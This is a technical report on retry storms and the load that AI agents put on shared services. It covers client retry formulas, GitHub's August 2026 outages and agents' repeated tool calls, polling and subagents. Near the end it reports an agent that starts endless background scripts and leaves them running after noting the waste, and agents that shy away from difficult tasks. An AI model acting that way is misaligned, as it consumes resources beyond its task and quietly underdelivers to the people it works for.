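These waits exclude random variation and apply when the server's response doesn't suggest how long to wait. Libraries from the same provider can differ. According to Mintlify, OpenAI's Ruby library has the same first delay and cap, but its waits grow with the square of the retry count instead of doubling.

Anthropic's Python library also makes three attempts by default. Supermodel Tools, a site that documents open-source code, reproduces the function that calculates its waits. Without a usable hint from the server, the wait before retry k, counting from zero, is

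d_k = min(d_max, d_0 · 2^k) · (1 − U/4)

where d_0 is the first delay, d_max is the cap and U is a random number between 0 and 1. The random part shortens each wait by at most a quarter. With OpenAI's constants, every client would make its first retry between 0.375 and 0.5 seconds after the refusal, whereas full jitter would spread the retries from zero to 0.5.

This range is narrow for a large group. With these waits, the 200 agents in the earlier example would finish all their retries within about 1.5 seconds. The limiter admits 50 calls at first and only 75 more in that time, so at least 75 of the 200 would fail. Google's library waits long enough to get all 200 through. Its jitter may also be much wider. Mintlify gives a formula in which each wait varies between zero and twice its nominal length, but Google Cloud describes the jitter only as a random addition to the delay.

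If a server sends a retry-after value of up to 60 seconds, Anthropic's library waits exactly that long, without the jitter that OpenAI recommends.

If a server specifies a delay longer than 60 seconds, the library ignores it and uses its own formula. A client told to wait two minutes could therefore retry much sooner than one told to wait 30 seconds. OpenAI instead recommends that clients stop retrying if the requested delay is longer than they support. It also warns that its libraries handle long delays differently depending on version and configuration.

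By default, OpenAI's Python library allows each attempt ten minutes and retries up to twice after a timeout, so a call that gets no answer could take half an hour to fail.

Anthropic's wait function uses only the number of retries so far and the server's last hint about how long to wait, so it doesn't take other calls into account. The retry quota in AWS's libraries does depend on whether other calls succeed.

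### When a framework's retries wrap a library's

Strands Agents makes up to six attempts at a model call, and the library underneath it can retry each of those attempts. One call could therefore become 18 requests with a library that makes three attempts, or 30 with Google's, which makes five. These totals assume that the library's retries are left on and that every attempt fails with an error that both layers retry.

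Retries slow down after the first minute, which limits the damage. With OpenAI's constants underneath, one failing call would send 12 requests in the first minute, because the framework's early waits are short, and three in each of the next two minutes. Under a limit of 60 requests a minute that counts refused ones, five such calls could use up the whole allowance in the first minute without succeeding. In the second minute they would send only 15 requests in total, which leaves room for recovery unless new calls keep arriving.

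In *Gemini 503 issue*, another thread on Google's forum, a developer describes what seems to be such nesting. The developer's own code retried four times, with waits of up to 120 seconds, on top of the retries in Google's library, and both layers ran out of attempts. With five attempts in each layer, one call could have produced 25 requests, and a batch of 500 documents, the largest the developer mentions, could have produced up to 12,500. The real number may have been slightly higher, because the developer says the library's retries lasted about 31 seconds, which matches five doubling waits rather than the four that Google documents.

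OpenAI advises developers who write their own retry code to switch off the library's retries or count them toward the limit. Liu and Melendez (2026), in *Build Resilient LLM Applications on Vertex AI and Reduce 429 Errors*, recommend the library's built-in retries and also mention a plugin that catches 429s in Google's framework for agents, but they don't say that using both could multiply the requests.

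### Datadog's figures

Datadog sells companies software for monitoring their programs. Its 2026 report, *State of AI Engineering*, covers records of model calls from more than a thousand customers.

| | February 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls that returned an error | 5% | 2% |
| Share of those errors caused by rate limits | 60% | Almost a third |
| Refused calls as a share of all calls | 3% | About 0.7% |

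Datadog published the first two rows, and the third is their product. Refusals totaled nearly 8.4 million in March, which implies between one and two billion model calls, given the rounding in the percentages.

Rate limits were the most common cause of failed calls in both February and March, but the refusal rate fell more than fourfold between the two months. Datadog doesn't explain the drop, and it describes its method only for March. A few large customers or a week of problems at one provider in February could have caused it. The figures cover model calls from all kinds of production software, not only agents, and Datadog acknowledges that its customers are an imperfect sample of the market.

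Datadog counts every 429 as a rate-limit error. The total therefore probably includes calls from customers who had reached a spending limit, and it leaves out the overload errors that Anthropic and OpenAI report with other codes. A few badly written programs could also account for much of the total. Four programs that each made one call a second on an account without credit would produce more than ten million refusals in a month.

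Estimating how much of the load came from retries requires knowing what Datadog counts as a call. Datadog examined the status of each "span", its term for a recorded operation, but doesn't say whether retries inside a client library get their own spans. If they do, retries after refusals can't outnumber refusals, because each one follows a refused attempt. If they don't, a recorded refusal means that every attempt failed, and the earlier attempts aren't recorded separately. The table assumes a library that makes three attempts.

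| What the refusal rate measures | Retries as a share of requests, February | Retries as a share of requests, March |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt, counted separately | At most 3% | At most 0.7% |
| Final results only, where calls either succeed at once or fail three times | 6% | 1.4% |
| Final results only, with each attempt failing independently | 29% | 19% |

The third row probably overstates retries' share of requests, because refusals come in bursts and an attempt that follows a refusal is more likely to fail. Even so, the published figures are consistent with retries being either negligible or more than a quarter of requests. The figures are also monthly averages, so they give little information about the share during an overload, which matters most for a retry storm.

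Datadog argues that limits shared across an organisation, many simultaneous calls and bursts of retries can exhaust a quota unpredictably, and that retrying refused calls can add to the load and lead to "a sustained system failure". This explanation is plausible, especially since OpenAI counts failed requests towards its limits, but Datadog didn't measure it. Datadog also attributes part of the problem to agents that run through too many steps or call too many tools at once, which can result from the model's choices. It doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes.

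System prompts, the instructions and tool descriptions that developers attach to calls, add load that comes from neither retries nor the model's decisions. In Datadog's data, they made up an estimated 69% of input tokens in March, based on character counts. Among models that support caching, only 28% of calls read anything from the cache. Under Anthropic's rules, cached input wouldn't count toward the limit, so caching all system prompts could cut the counted tokens to about a third. The saving would be smaller if customers already cache some of them. Even the highest estimate of retries in the table is a smaller share than 69%. Developers may therefore cause more refusals through the fixed text they send than through their retry settings, at least on an ordinary day.

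### Separating first attempts from retries

Few data distinguish first attempts from retries. Manifest routes agents' calls to model providers, and its *Google Gemini errors* reports that 120 teams encountered Gemini 429s in 30 days and 40 encountered overload errors. These are numbers of teams, so a team refused once counts as much as a team refused a million times.

In *~4–5% 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED Errors on Vertex AI*, a post on a Google forum, a developer named Andreescu reports sending 1,987 requests to Gemini models through Google Cloud. The software tried each request up to six times, with exponential backoff and jitter, but 91 requests (about 4.6%) still ended in a 429 error.

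Each of those 91 requests must have failed six times, on the first attempt and on five retries, which makes 455 retries in total. Retries therefore added at least 23% to the number of requests, and at least 22% of all attempts failed. Counting only final results gives a failure rate of 4.6%. The number of retries was probably higher, because some requests must have succeeded after a retry or two.

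Andreescu also reports that errors were close to zero for several days and then concentrated on particular days. Retries would have been much more frequent on those days than on average. If half of the requests on a bad day failed all six attempts and the other half succeeded on the first, the software would have made 3.5 attempts per request.

According to Andreescu, usage was well below the project's quota. If so, the retries can't have caused the refusals by using it up. The likely cause is a shortage of the capacity that Google Cloud's customers share, as another participant in the thread suggested. A few hundred extra requests make no difference to a pool of that size, but thousands of customers' libraries retrying during the same spike could make the shortage considerably worse. Only Google has the records that would show whether this happens.

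## GitHub's outages of August 2026

After an outage on 17 August 2026, GitHub disclosed how much retries by client software had raised the load on one of its services. Such figures are missing for the model providers.

GitHub (2026) listed five incidents in its availability report for August. Outside suppliers caused two of them, a cloud database failure on 20 August and trouble at the provider of one AI model on 27 August. In the other three, on 6, 17 and 26 August, GitHub's own systems ran out of capacity. Repeated software retries prolonged the outages of 6 and 17 August.

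### 17 August: a data centre fills up

Errors began at 13:28 UTC and lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes. The monthly report gives 7 hours and 35 minutes, measured from 13:40, when GitHub opened the incident. Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) reproduces the explanation from GitHub's status page. At the peak, about 20% of requests to the website and the API failed, as did about half of archive and raw file downloads.

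Traffic had reached a new peak in the Central US data centre, partly because GitHub was moving its services there. In its availability report for July, GitHub (2026) set a target of 70% of read traffic in Central US for the quarter. Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, writes in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that Microsoft's cloud, Azure, carried 12% of the platform's load in May and about 58% in August. Central US was GitHub's main Azure region, so the load there probably rose almost fivefold in three months, even without counting any growth in total traffic.

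The first component to fail was a sidecar, a small proxy program that runs beside a copy of a service and handles its network traffic. GitHub manages its sidecars with Istio, a "service mesh", and each sidecar can handle only a limited number of requests at once. Automatic scaling should have added more copies of the service, each with its own sidecar, but the scaling policy was based on the load on the service and did not account for the sidecar's limit.

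A full sidecar can make the service behind it look less busy. For example, a sidecar limited to 100 requests at once can pass up to 2,000 requests a second if each takes 50 milliseconds, but only 500 if replies slow to 200 milliseconds. The service then receives less work, so the scaling policy doesn't add copies.

The trouble spread to four load-balancer nodes, which use a program called HAProxy to distribute incoming connections among servers. Each node can track only a limited number of open connections, or network flows. The nodes probably reached that limit because slow replies kept connections open longer, though GitHub doesn't explain this link. The checks that GitHub's gateway uses to verify who is making a request passed through these nodes. When those checks slowed down or failed, many other services returned errors too.

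The gateway's code then retried, which overloaded the internal load balancers further. GitHub calls this retry logic "optimistic". A retry often succeeds after an isolated fault, but it only adds work for a load balancer that is already full.

In *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, Hochstein (2026), an engineer who blogs about software failures, interprets the incident as a chain in which more outside traffic saturated the sidecars, then the load balancers, and authentication failed. He sees no sign that a rise in authentication requests started it. He also distinguishes the gateway's retries from those of client software calling the Copilot Token Service.

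### The retry bug in VS Code

Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, runs inside editors such as Microsoft's VS Code. The Copilot Token Service issues the credentials that these programs need. (Such a token proves identity and has nothing to do with the word fragments that model providers count.)

During the outage, slow replies from one internal endpoint triggered a dormant bug in VS Code that could make a failed token operation generate many extra requests and enter a retry loop. Traffic to the Copilot Token Service rose from its normal 7,000–9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000.

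A single retry layer that makes at most three attempts could not have done this, because it can only triple the load. A bug that sends several new requests after each failure can do much more. If a share p of requests fails and every failure leads to m new requests, the normal load is multiplied by

1 + mp + (mp)² + … = 1 / (1 − mp)

as long as mp is below 1. With m = 2, the load rises by only 2% when one request in a hundred fails, but tenfold when 45% fail. From 50% on, it grows until something else slows the clients. GitHub hasn't published m or p, so these numbers only illustrate how such a bug could stay hidden on ordinary days.

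Huang and colleagues' rule for retries implies that, with tenfold amplification, the service would be safe from a lasting overload only if its normal traffic stayed below a tenth of its capacity.

### How the engineers ended it

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:28 | Errors begin |
| 14:31 | GitHub reports degraded availability for Copilot |
| 16:36 | Most services have recovered |
| 18:03 | GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as tests, has recovered |
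| 19:13 | GitHub reports that it has partly disabled token retries and sees improvement |
| 20:08 | Copilot authentication still fails in some applications |
| 21:02 | The Copilot Token Service has recovered |
| 21:15 | GitHub closes the incident |

The engineers first moved some of the failing traffic from Central US to Northern Virginia, which served it successfully. They then paused HAProxy on all four saturated nodes at the same time, which produced "immediate broad recovery". GitHub doesn't say why, but the pause probably dropped the connections that had filled the nodes and sent new ones elsewhere.

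The Copilot Token Service didn't recover with the rest because a retry storm was under way in Northern Virginia. Engineers changed the gateway's code to reduce its retries and made the load balancers refuse token requests with a 403 (Forbidden). Unlike a 429, a 403 normally means that retrying is pointless. The refusals were also immediate, whereas slow replies had set off the retry loop.

Finally, the engineers let token requests back in site by site. Suppose the service can answer 20,000 requests a second while looping clients send 80,000. If all the clients return at once, most wait too long and keep looping. If the engineers first readmit sites that together send 15,000, the service can answer them all. Those clients then stop looping and their traffic falls to about 1,500, which leaves room for the next group.

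GitHub's two accounts differ on when engineers reduced the gateway's retries. The monthly report places this step before the four nodes were paused, while the status page describes it as part of the repair in Northern Virginia. The engineers may have reduced retries more than once.

The Copilot Token Service recovered almost four and a half hours after most other services. That period makes up 57% of the outage but affected far fewer functions than the first three hours. The delay looks like a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its trigger is gone, because engineers still had to turn requests away to restore the service after Central US had recovered. But GitHub doesn't report when the slow endpoint returned to normal, so part of the original fault may have persisted.

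At 20:08 GitHub reported that Copilot still worked through its command-line program and the GitHub App. This suggests that whether Copilot worked depended on the client's code and not on what people or agents were doing with it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the unaffected programs may get their credentials in a different way.

### What GitHub promised

Fedorov promised consistent retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts for calls between GitHub's services. A retry budget of 10% of all requests would have limited traffic to about 10,000 requests a second, including retries, at the normal load of 9,000. The promise doesn't cover calls from VS Code, which runs on users' computers. GitHub lists the VS Code fix separately, and that fix can take effect only as users install new versions. Hochstein notes that nobody can push out a fix for an editor in the middle of an outage,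 so responders have to act on the server side.

Fedorov also writes that no code or configuration change caused the outages of 6 and 17 August. According to the status page, the sidecar failed to scale because of a "misconfigured policy". The two accounts are compatible because the policy was already wrong before 17 August and did no visible harm until traffic reached the sidecar's limit.

### 6 August: runners that retried revoked jobs

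Eleven days earlier, GitHub Actions had failed for 10 hours and 42 minutes. A routine deployment to an internal service replaced running copies of the software, which briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic shifted to the other sites and pushed them past their limits. Sidecars ran short of processor time and memory, and errors spread. GitHub rolled the deployment back and confirmed that the new software was not at fault.

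At the peak, 71% of workflow runs failed and 75% of the rest started more than five minutes late, according to GitHub figures in International Business Times' *GitHub Down Now*. About 7% of runs therefore avoided both problems.

A dormant bug then slowed the recovery. Runners, the machines that carry out the jobs, received jobs that GitHub had already revoked. They kept retrying these instead of taking valid work, which made the backlog self-reinforcing. On 17 August retries added requests, whereas here they occupied the runners needed to clear the queue. This reduced Actions' capacity, so Huang and colleagues' safe limit would have overstated the load Actions could handle.

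GitHub's engineers added capacity, throttled incoming work and deployed fixes that stopped runners from trying to acquire invalid jobs. They also had to raise internal rate limits that were slowing the recovery.

### 26 August: no automatic brake

On 26 August a burst of events arrived during the daily peak, when a database that Actions shares with other services was already near its limit. The primary database server saturated and jobs failed to start. The incident lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes.

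GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker to reduce incoming work when the database showed signs of stress. Engineers switched to a replica, which helped only partly, and then throttled events by hand. They first set the throttles slightly too high to protect the database and had to raise them slowly afterwards. GitHub promised an automatic breaker that would limit work at the entrance to Actions rather than in each client.

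GitHub doesn't report a retry storm on 26 August. It does plan to limit how often a service falls back to the primary server when a replica lags, so that fallbacks can't add to the pressure. Such fallbacks would be another case of recovery code adding load, but GitHub's report doesn't establish that this happened that day.

### Earlier failures that hit agent sessions

The Copilot coding agent, which works on tasks in GitHub's cloud, failed twice in March 2026. GitHub's *Issues with Copilot Coding Agent* (2026) attributes both failures to a credential problem that cut the service off from its database. On average, about 53% of requests failed on 19 March and about 99% failed on 20 March, after an incomplete repair, "with significant retry amplification".

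Users could not start new sessions on either day. A session that never starts has no model to decide on a retry, so much of the amplification probably came from automatic retries in software or from people trying again. GitHub gives no multiplier for the amplification.

GitHub's availability report for April (GitHub, 2026) describes another failure, in which a bug in the rate limiter applied a limit to all users instead of only the installation that had exceeded it. An update to client software had raised calls to an internal endpoint three- to fourfold, so calls reached the limit sooner. About 84% of new agent session requests were delayed, and the wait peaked at 54 minutes, compared with the normal 15 to 40 seconds. The bug and the client update caused these delays, even though the platform may have had room for the sessions.

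In May a newly enabled feature sent more calls to a shared component and pushed it past its rate limits. At the peak, about 24% of remote sessions failed to start, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026).

Retries also caused trouble at GitHub before the recent surge in activity. In August 2025, connections between load balancers and search servers became unreliable. Retries hid the problem at first, but the retry queues eventually overwhelmed the load balancers, and up to 75% of searches failed (GitHub, 2025).

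### Triggers and amplifiers

| Incident | Trigger | What made it larger or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 12 August 2025 | Unreliable connections | Queues of retries |
| Copilot coding agent, 20 March 2026 | Credential fault | Retries, multiplier unpublished |
| Actions, 6 August 2026 | Deployment that briefly reduced capacity | Runners stuck on revoked jobs |
| Central US, 17 August 2026 | Traffic peak and a sidecar that didn't scale | Gateway retries |
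| Copilot Token Service, 17 August 2026 | Slow replies from one endpoint | Retry loop in VS Code, about tenfold |
| Actions, 26 August 2026 | Burst of events at the daily peak | Throttles applied late and by hand |

Every row of the last column involves code, counting the missing automation on 26 August. The triggers are more mixed. A model's choices could have contributed directly to the traffic peak of 17 August and the burst of 26 August, since agents push code and open pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Those choices had no obvious part in the credential fault or the deployment.

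This report includes most of these incidents because GitHub mentioned retries, so they are not a random sample of failures. They show that code can turn a limited fault into a long outage, but not how often this happens. Retries played a part in two of GitHub's five incidents in August 2026.

### After August

GitHub's monthly *GitHub availability report* lists two incidents for September (Oleksy, 2026) and eight for October (Oleksy, 2026, published 13 November). These reports leave out many smaller disruptions. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026), which collects the posts on GitHub's status page, lists 27 incidents for August, 14 for September and 25 for October.

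Several of the October incidents involved overload. On 21 October, increased load on the platform that carries GitHub's internal events delayed pull requests for hours. On 30 October, an overloaded component caused a nine-minute burst of errors across many services.

The 23 October incident has the clearest cause. GitHub's Dependabot warns projects about security flaws in the software they use. When GitHub published a security advisory, its code generated so many events for affected projects that they filled Dependabot's queue and delayed the processing of new code. This resembles a thundering herd. GitHub moved the events to a separate stream and limited them to a fixed rate.

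GitHub didn't mention retries in its status posts from 22 to 30 October, but it had yet to publish the causes of several of those incidents. On 9 November it opened another incident, *Increased timeouts due to surge in anonymous users* (2026). It didn't identify the users in its first notice. They might have been people, scrapers (programs that copy web content in bulk) or agents working without an account.

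### How fast the traffic grew

Fedorov reports that monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by his August post. Kumari (2026), in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, gives GitHub's September figure as 7.38 billion, more than five times the number a year earlier.

Taken together, these figures would mean that commits multiplied by about 2.5 in a month or so, after taking four months to double. Other counts don't show such a jump:

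| Measure | Fedorov's post, August | GitHub's September figures, from Kumari |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 2.9 billion a month | 7.38 billion a month |
| Completed Actions runs | About 115 million a day at the end of the chart | 3.26 billion a month, or 109 million a day |
| Pushes | Not given | 3.35 billion a month |

Fedorov's chart of Actions runs dips every week, so its values must be daily, and they agree well with the September total. A push uploads one or more commits to GitHub, so the counts of 3.35 billion pushes and 2.9 billion commits probably don't cover the same activity.

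The year-earlier comparison is also hard to reconcile with Fedorov's figures. It implies fewer than 1.5 billion commits in September 2025, about the same as his figure for April 2026, although his chart shows growth accelerating in between. GitHub probably counted commits in two different ways, perhaps with a narrower definition in August. The doubling since April and the fivefold rise over a year can each be correct, but joining the two series would exaggerate the growth.

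GitHub connects this growth with agents in the headline of its annual Octoverse report, which describes record commits and pushes "as developers build with agents". Fedorov's post doesn't mention agents. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* connects the growth with AI-written code, but that connection is Engadget's own. None of these sources gives the share of commits that agents made.

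The extra work begins with people who assign tasks, models that decide when to save or push their changes, and timers that start jobs. Other software then multiplies that work. According to GitHub figures that Kumari cites, one push can cause thousands of additional reads by systems that test the code and scan it for flaws. One decision by an agent can therefore lead to thousands of requests that no model chose to make, even if every request succeeds on the first attempt.

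The tenfold surge of 17 August came on top of this growth. If token requests had doubled since April along with commits, from 4,000 to 8,000 a second, and the bug had then multiplied them by ten, there would have been 76,000 more requests a second than in April. Growth alone would account for 4,000 of these, the bug alone for 36,000, and the interaction between the two for the other 36,000. On these assumptions, retry code would account for between 47% and 95% of the excess, depending on how much of the interaction is attributed to it, and the outage might not have started at all without the growth in traffic.

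### What the public accounts leave out

Hochstein wanted a diagram showing how the load balancers, the gateway and the service with the failing sidecar fit together. The status page refers to "an Istio sidecar pod", and he doubts that a single one was enough to start the outage, but GitHub doesn't clarify this. He also wanted an account of how the engineers found the cause. Their updates alternated between announcing that they had identified the problem and reporting that it continued. GitHub also doesn't say whether the outage hindered the engineers, who had to use a pull request to change the gateway's retry code while pull requests were failing.

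GitHub also hasn't published the capacity of the Copilot Token Service, the gateway's retry settings or the number of VS Code installations caught in the loop, all of which are needed to measure the amplification. GitHub says scraping attacks on its download servers hampered the recovery, but it doesn't give their size or origin.

GitHub doesn't say how much of the surge came from agent sessions, and its write-up doesn't separate VS Code users who type code themselves from those who direct agents. More agent sessions could have meant more editors needing credentials, and so more clients in the retry loop. But the logic for resending requests was in the editor's code, whether or not the user was directing agents.

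## Load that comes from the model's own choices

Unlike the VS Code bug, which resent token requests without any model taking part, some load comes from models' own choices. A model can call a failing tool again, keep checking whether a job has finished, start dozens of helpers or hold a file that other agents need. These choices are the best evidence against the view that agents congest shared services mainly through code that runs without the model. A week of GitHub Copilot traffic supports this, since loops of failed actions and retries made up roughly two fifths of model calls. Most other measurements come from test questions, where no other agents compete for the service, so they show wasted calls but not congestion.

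### Repeated tool calls

*CARE-PO* (2026) measured how often agents repeated tool calls on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an assistant answers by searching and using other tools. The agents ran on a nine-billion-parameter model, before and after training that reduced its calls. Of their 7,964 tool calls, 1,307 nearly duplicated an earlier one, and a language model labelled 96.9% of these as blind retries. These duplicates multiplied the load by about 1.2, whereas a library that makes three attempts can triple it during an outage.

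In *MEMTRACK* (2025), agents followed a project across the chat program Slack, the ticket system Linear and code files, and about 20% of their tool calls were redundant. One agent based on GPT-5 listed all Slack messages in its 11th call and again in its 23rd. In another run it fetched the same ticket in its 8th and 25th calls. Repeats like these seem to happen when a model loses track of what it has already read. They add fairly steady load that doesn't rise when the service is overloaded, so they can't sustain an overload the way retries can.

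Repeats after a failure are more dangerous. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions from knowledge bases and Wikipedia. In one setup, the model chose one tool call at a time, seeing each result before choosing the next. In the other, it planned all its calls in advance and replanned only if a call failed. The table shows the share of questions on which Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call with identical arguments.

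| Questions | One call at a time | Whole plan first |
|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (knowledge base) | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| GrailQA (knowledge base) | 29.3% | 1.9% |
| GraphQ (knowledge base) | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| HotpotQA, with a search tool that returns one document instead of ten | 66.9% | 13.9% |

The weaker search tool failed more often, and the model repeated itself more when using it. In one example, Gemini asked whether the film director John Schlesinger was a writer and producer, got an error, reworded the search twice, and then resent the third version unchanged.

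Models differ a lot in how often they repeat calls. GPT-4.1 mini repeated a call on at most 2.1% of questions in any of the standard tests. GPT-5 mini did so on 39.5% of the HotpotQA questions but on no more than 3.2% elsewhere. These figures count questions with at least one repeat, so they don't show how many extra calls the models made.

Even when a model chooses to repeat itself, that choice can depend heavily on the harness, whose designer decides whether the model plans one step or the whole task. On GraphQ, the same model's repetition fell from 36% with one-step planning to zero with whole-task planning. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write out the rest of the plan leads the model to reconsider its approach.

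A request that times out may still have succeeded. If an agent repeats a request to create a ticket, for example, it may create a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents created far fewer duplicates when they checked the result before trying again. This doesn't necessarily reduce the number of requests, though. A check takes one request, the same as a blind retry, and if the first request failed, the agent still has to retry.

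### When both the library and the model retry

Anthropic tells developers to return a tool's error to the model as text. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude corrects and retries an invalid request two or three times before it apologises to the user. Libraries don't usually resend invalid requests, because they would fail again. But when a service is overloaded, the library and the model may both retry.

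Suppose each attempt fails with probability p and the library makes up to n attempts. The model learns of a failure only if all n attempts fail, which happens with probability pⁿ. If it then calls the tool again with probability r, the expected number of requests is

(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p) × 1 / (1 − r pⁿ)

The first factor is the average number of attempts with one layer of retries, and the second accounts for the model's repeats. The table assumes three attempts and a model that tries again after half of the failures returned to it.

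| Attempts that fail | Library retries only | Model retries only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 1.82 | 4.26 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 6 |

When half of the attempts fail, a failure reaches the model on only one call in eight, so the model's retries add only 7% to the load. In a complete outage they double the load. Each call then produces five extra requests, of which two come from the library's retries alone, one from the model's alone and two from the combination. The library therefore accounts for between 40% and 80% of the extra requests, depending on how many of the last two are attributed to it.

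The wording of the error affects r, as the tests of rate-limit messages showed. A model can also respond better than a retry library because it can switch to another tool, which takes load off the failing one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that telling an agent a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well". Anthropic combines this with ordinary retry code.

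The model's retries are also slower, because each one needs a new reply from the model. Reply times vary, which adds some jitter. But each retry also sends the conversation to the model provider again, so a failure at GitHub can add load at Anthropic or OpenAI even when their services are working normally.

### Polling and endless loops

An agent that is waiting for something, such as a test run or a message, may keep checking for it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers probed a group of agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. In one case, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days.

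By then the conversation had used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 300 an hour. The total is about a third of the input to one average compaction call in Chang and colleagues' coding-agent data. The loop was long but put almost no load on the provider, and it began with a person's instruction. The incident that inspired the test had also looked like an endless loop, and the agents' owner shut one of them down, but a user turned out to have been prompting them every few messages.

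Another test led to more troublesome polling. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch the file for staleness. Ash started two background scripts that ran forever and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, it listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left the scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Once Ash had started the scripts, they no longer needed the model, and their load came from ordinary code running on a timer.

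Yet Ash handled a similar request sensibly. When the researcher asked it to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing changed, it lengthened the pauses between checks and stopped after about three minutes. Shapira and colleagues also found that their agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless told to, though bugs in OpenClaw's scheduler may have contributed.

Programmers can stop a model from continuing indefinitely by setting a limit in the harness. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that can keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects (0.7%). The true share is probably higher, because their tool finds only loops visible in the code and can't tell when an agent repeats itself without making progress.

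In the Bisheng project, a loop calls the model again whenever the model's reply asks for a web search. Each round adds the search request and its result to the conversation, so the calls also get longer. The loop has no timeout or limit on rounds, so the number of calls depends on when the model stops asking for searches. Common frameworks such as LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK provide limits, but Hou and colleagues note that developers leave them out, set them wrongly or put them around code other than the loop.

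Claude Code leaves more of the polling schedule to the model but limits how long a loop can last. Its `/loop` command reruns a prompt at intervals. According to Anthropic, if the user gives no interval, Claude picks a delay of one minute to one hour after each round, with shorter waits while a build is finishing. If Claude neither sets a new delay nor ends the loop, the program wakes it once more after about 20 minutes and then stops unless Claude reschedules. A recurring task expires after seven days, and a session can hold up to 50 tasks. These limits are loose, since a task that runs every minute could run about 10,000 times before it expires.

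### Starting many helpers

A lead agent can split a task among subagents, each with its own conversation. Anthropic's research feature works this way, and its early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. If each made ten tool calls, the query would cause 500 calls.

Anthropic's engineers solved this with rules in the lead agent's prompt:

| Task | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
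| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | Not fixed |

Under these rules, the simple query would need at most ten calls. The engineers don't say how often the early agents started so many helpers or whether this overloaded anything. They report that agents in general use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so splitting up the work makes customers reach their token limits sooner.

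Subagents start together, whereas repeated calls happen one after another. The lead agent now usually starts three to five subagents at once, and each may use three or more tools in parallel. Five subagents using three tools each send 15 calls at nearly the same moment, and the early groups of 50 could have sent 150. If a provider enforced a low per-minute limit second by second, it could refuse most of the 50 subagents' first model calls, and library retries would then multiply the number of requests.

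Vague instructions also led subagents to duplicate work. In one case, a subagent researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The load here depended on how the lead agent worded its instructions as well as how many subagents it started.

### Waiting for a lock

The clearest account of agents slowing one another down through their own behaviour comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments in which many agents worked on one project. At first, all the agents ranked equally. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock, which only one agent could hold at a time, was meant to stop two agents from taking the same task.

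The agents held the lock too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, others tried to acquire it when they already had it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents had the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

If each agent holds a single shared lock for a share h of its working time, the group can do no more than the work of 1/h agents. When the lock limits a group to the work of two or three agents, this suggests that each agent holds it for a third to a half of its working time. To keep twenty agents busy, each could hold it for at most 5% of that time. An ordinary program can update a file in milliseconds, but an agent that keeps the lock while it decides what to do holds it for at least one model call. It therefore holds the lock longer when the model provider slows down.

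Lin doesn't say how the team measured throughput. The problem was partly one of design, because the harness relied on the models to release the lock. A lock that expired automatically would have freed the file after a failure, but an agent that was still working could then have lost the lock. Locking remained a bottleneck even when it worked correctly.

Cursor's team next let agents read the file freely and rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. The same method led to many repeated attempts in Brooker's simulation of clients updating the same database row. At Cursor it was simpler and more robust than locks, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

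Cursor finally split its agents into planners, which create tasks and can start other planners, and workers, which each complete one task without coordinating with other workers. Hundreds of workers could then push changes to the same branch with few conflicts. Lin writes that the harness and the models matter, "but the prompts matter more". According to *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026), Cursor was offering long-running agents to all customers on three of its plans by February 2026.

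### Start times and the jitter that spreads them

When a user asks for a task "every morning", the model may choose the exact time. If many models choose nine o'clock, their tasks start together. Claude Code shifts one-time tasks only if they fall on the hour or half hour, which suggests that requests bunch there. But many users ask for a round hour themselves, and Anthropic doesn't publish how often Claude picks one unprompted.

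Claude also rounds some intervals. If a user asks for a task to run every 7 or 90 minutes, Claude picks the nearest interval that the scheduling format can express neatly and tells the user. Requests for slightly different intervals can therefore end up on the same schedule.

Anthropic explains that without jitter, many sessions would call its API at the same moment, so Claude Code delays a recurring task by up to half the time until its next run, with a maximum of 30 minutes. A one-time task set for the hour or half hour can start up to 90 seconds early. According to another version of the documentation, Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, Claude Code derives each task's delay from its ID, so a given task always gets the same delay.

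Other products use narrower ranges. The coding agent Qoder delays recurring tasks by up to 10% of their interval, capped at 15 minutes, and WorkBuddy's *Scheduled Tasks* describes the same rule. Anthropic's desktop app delays each local task by a few minutes.

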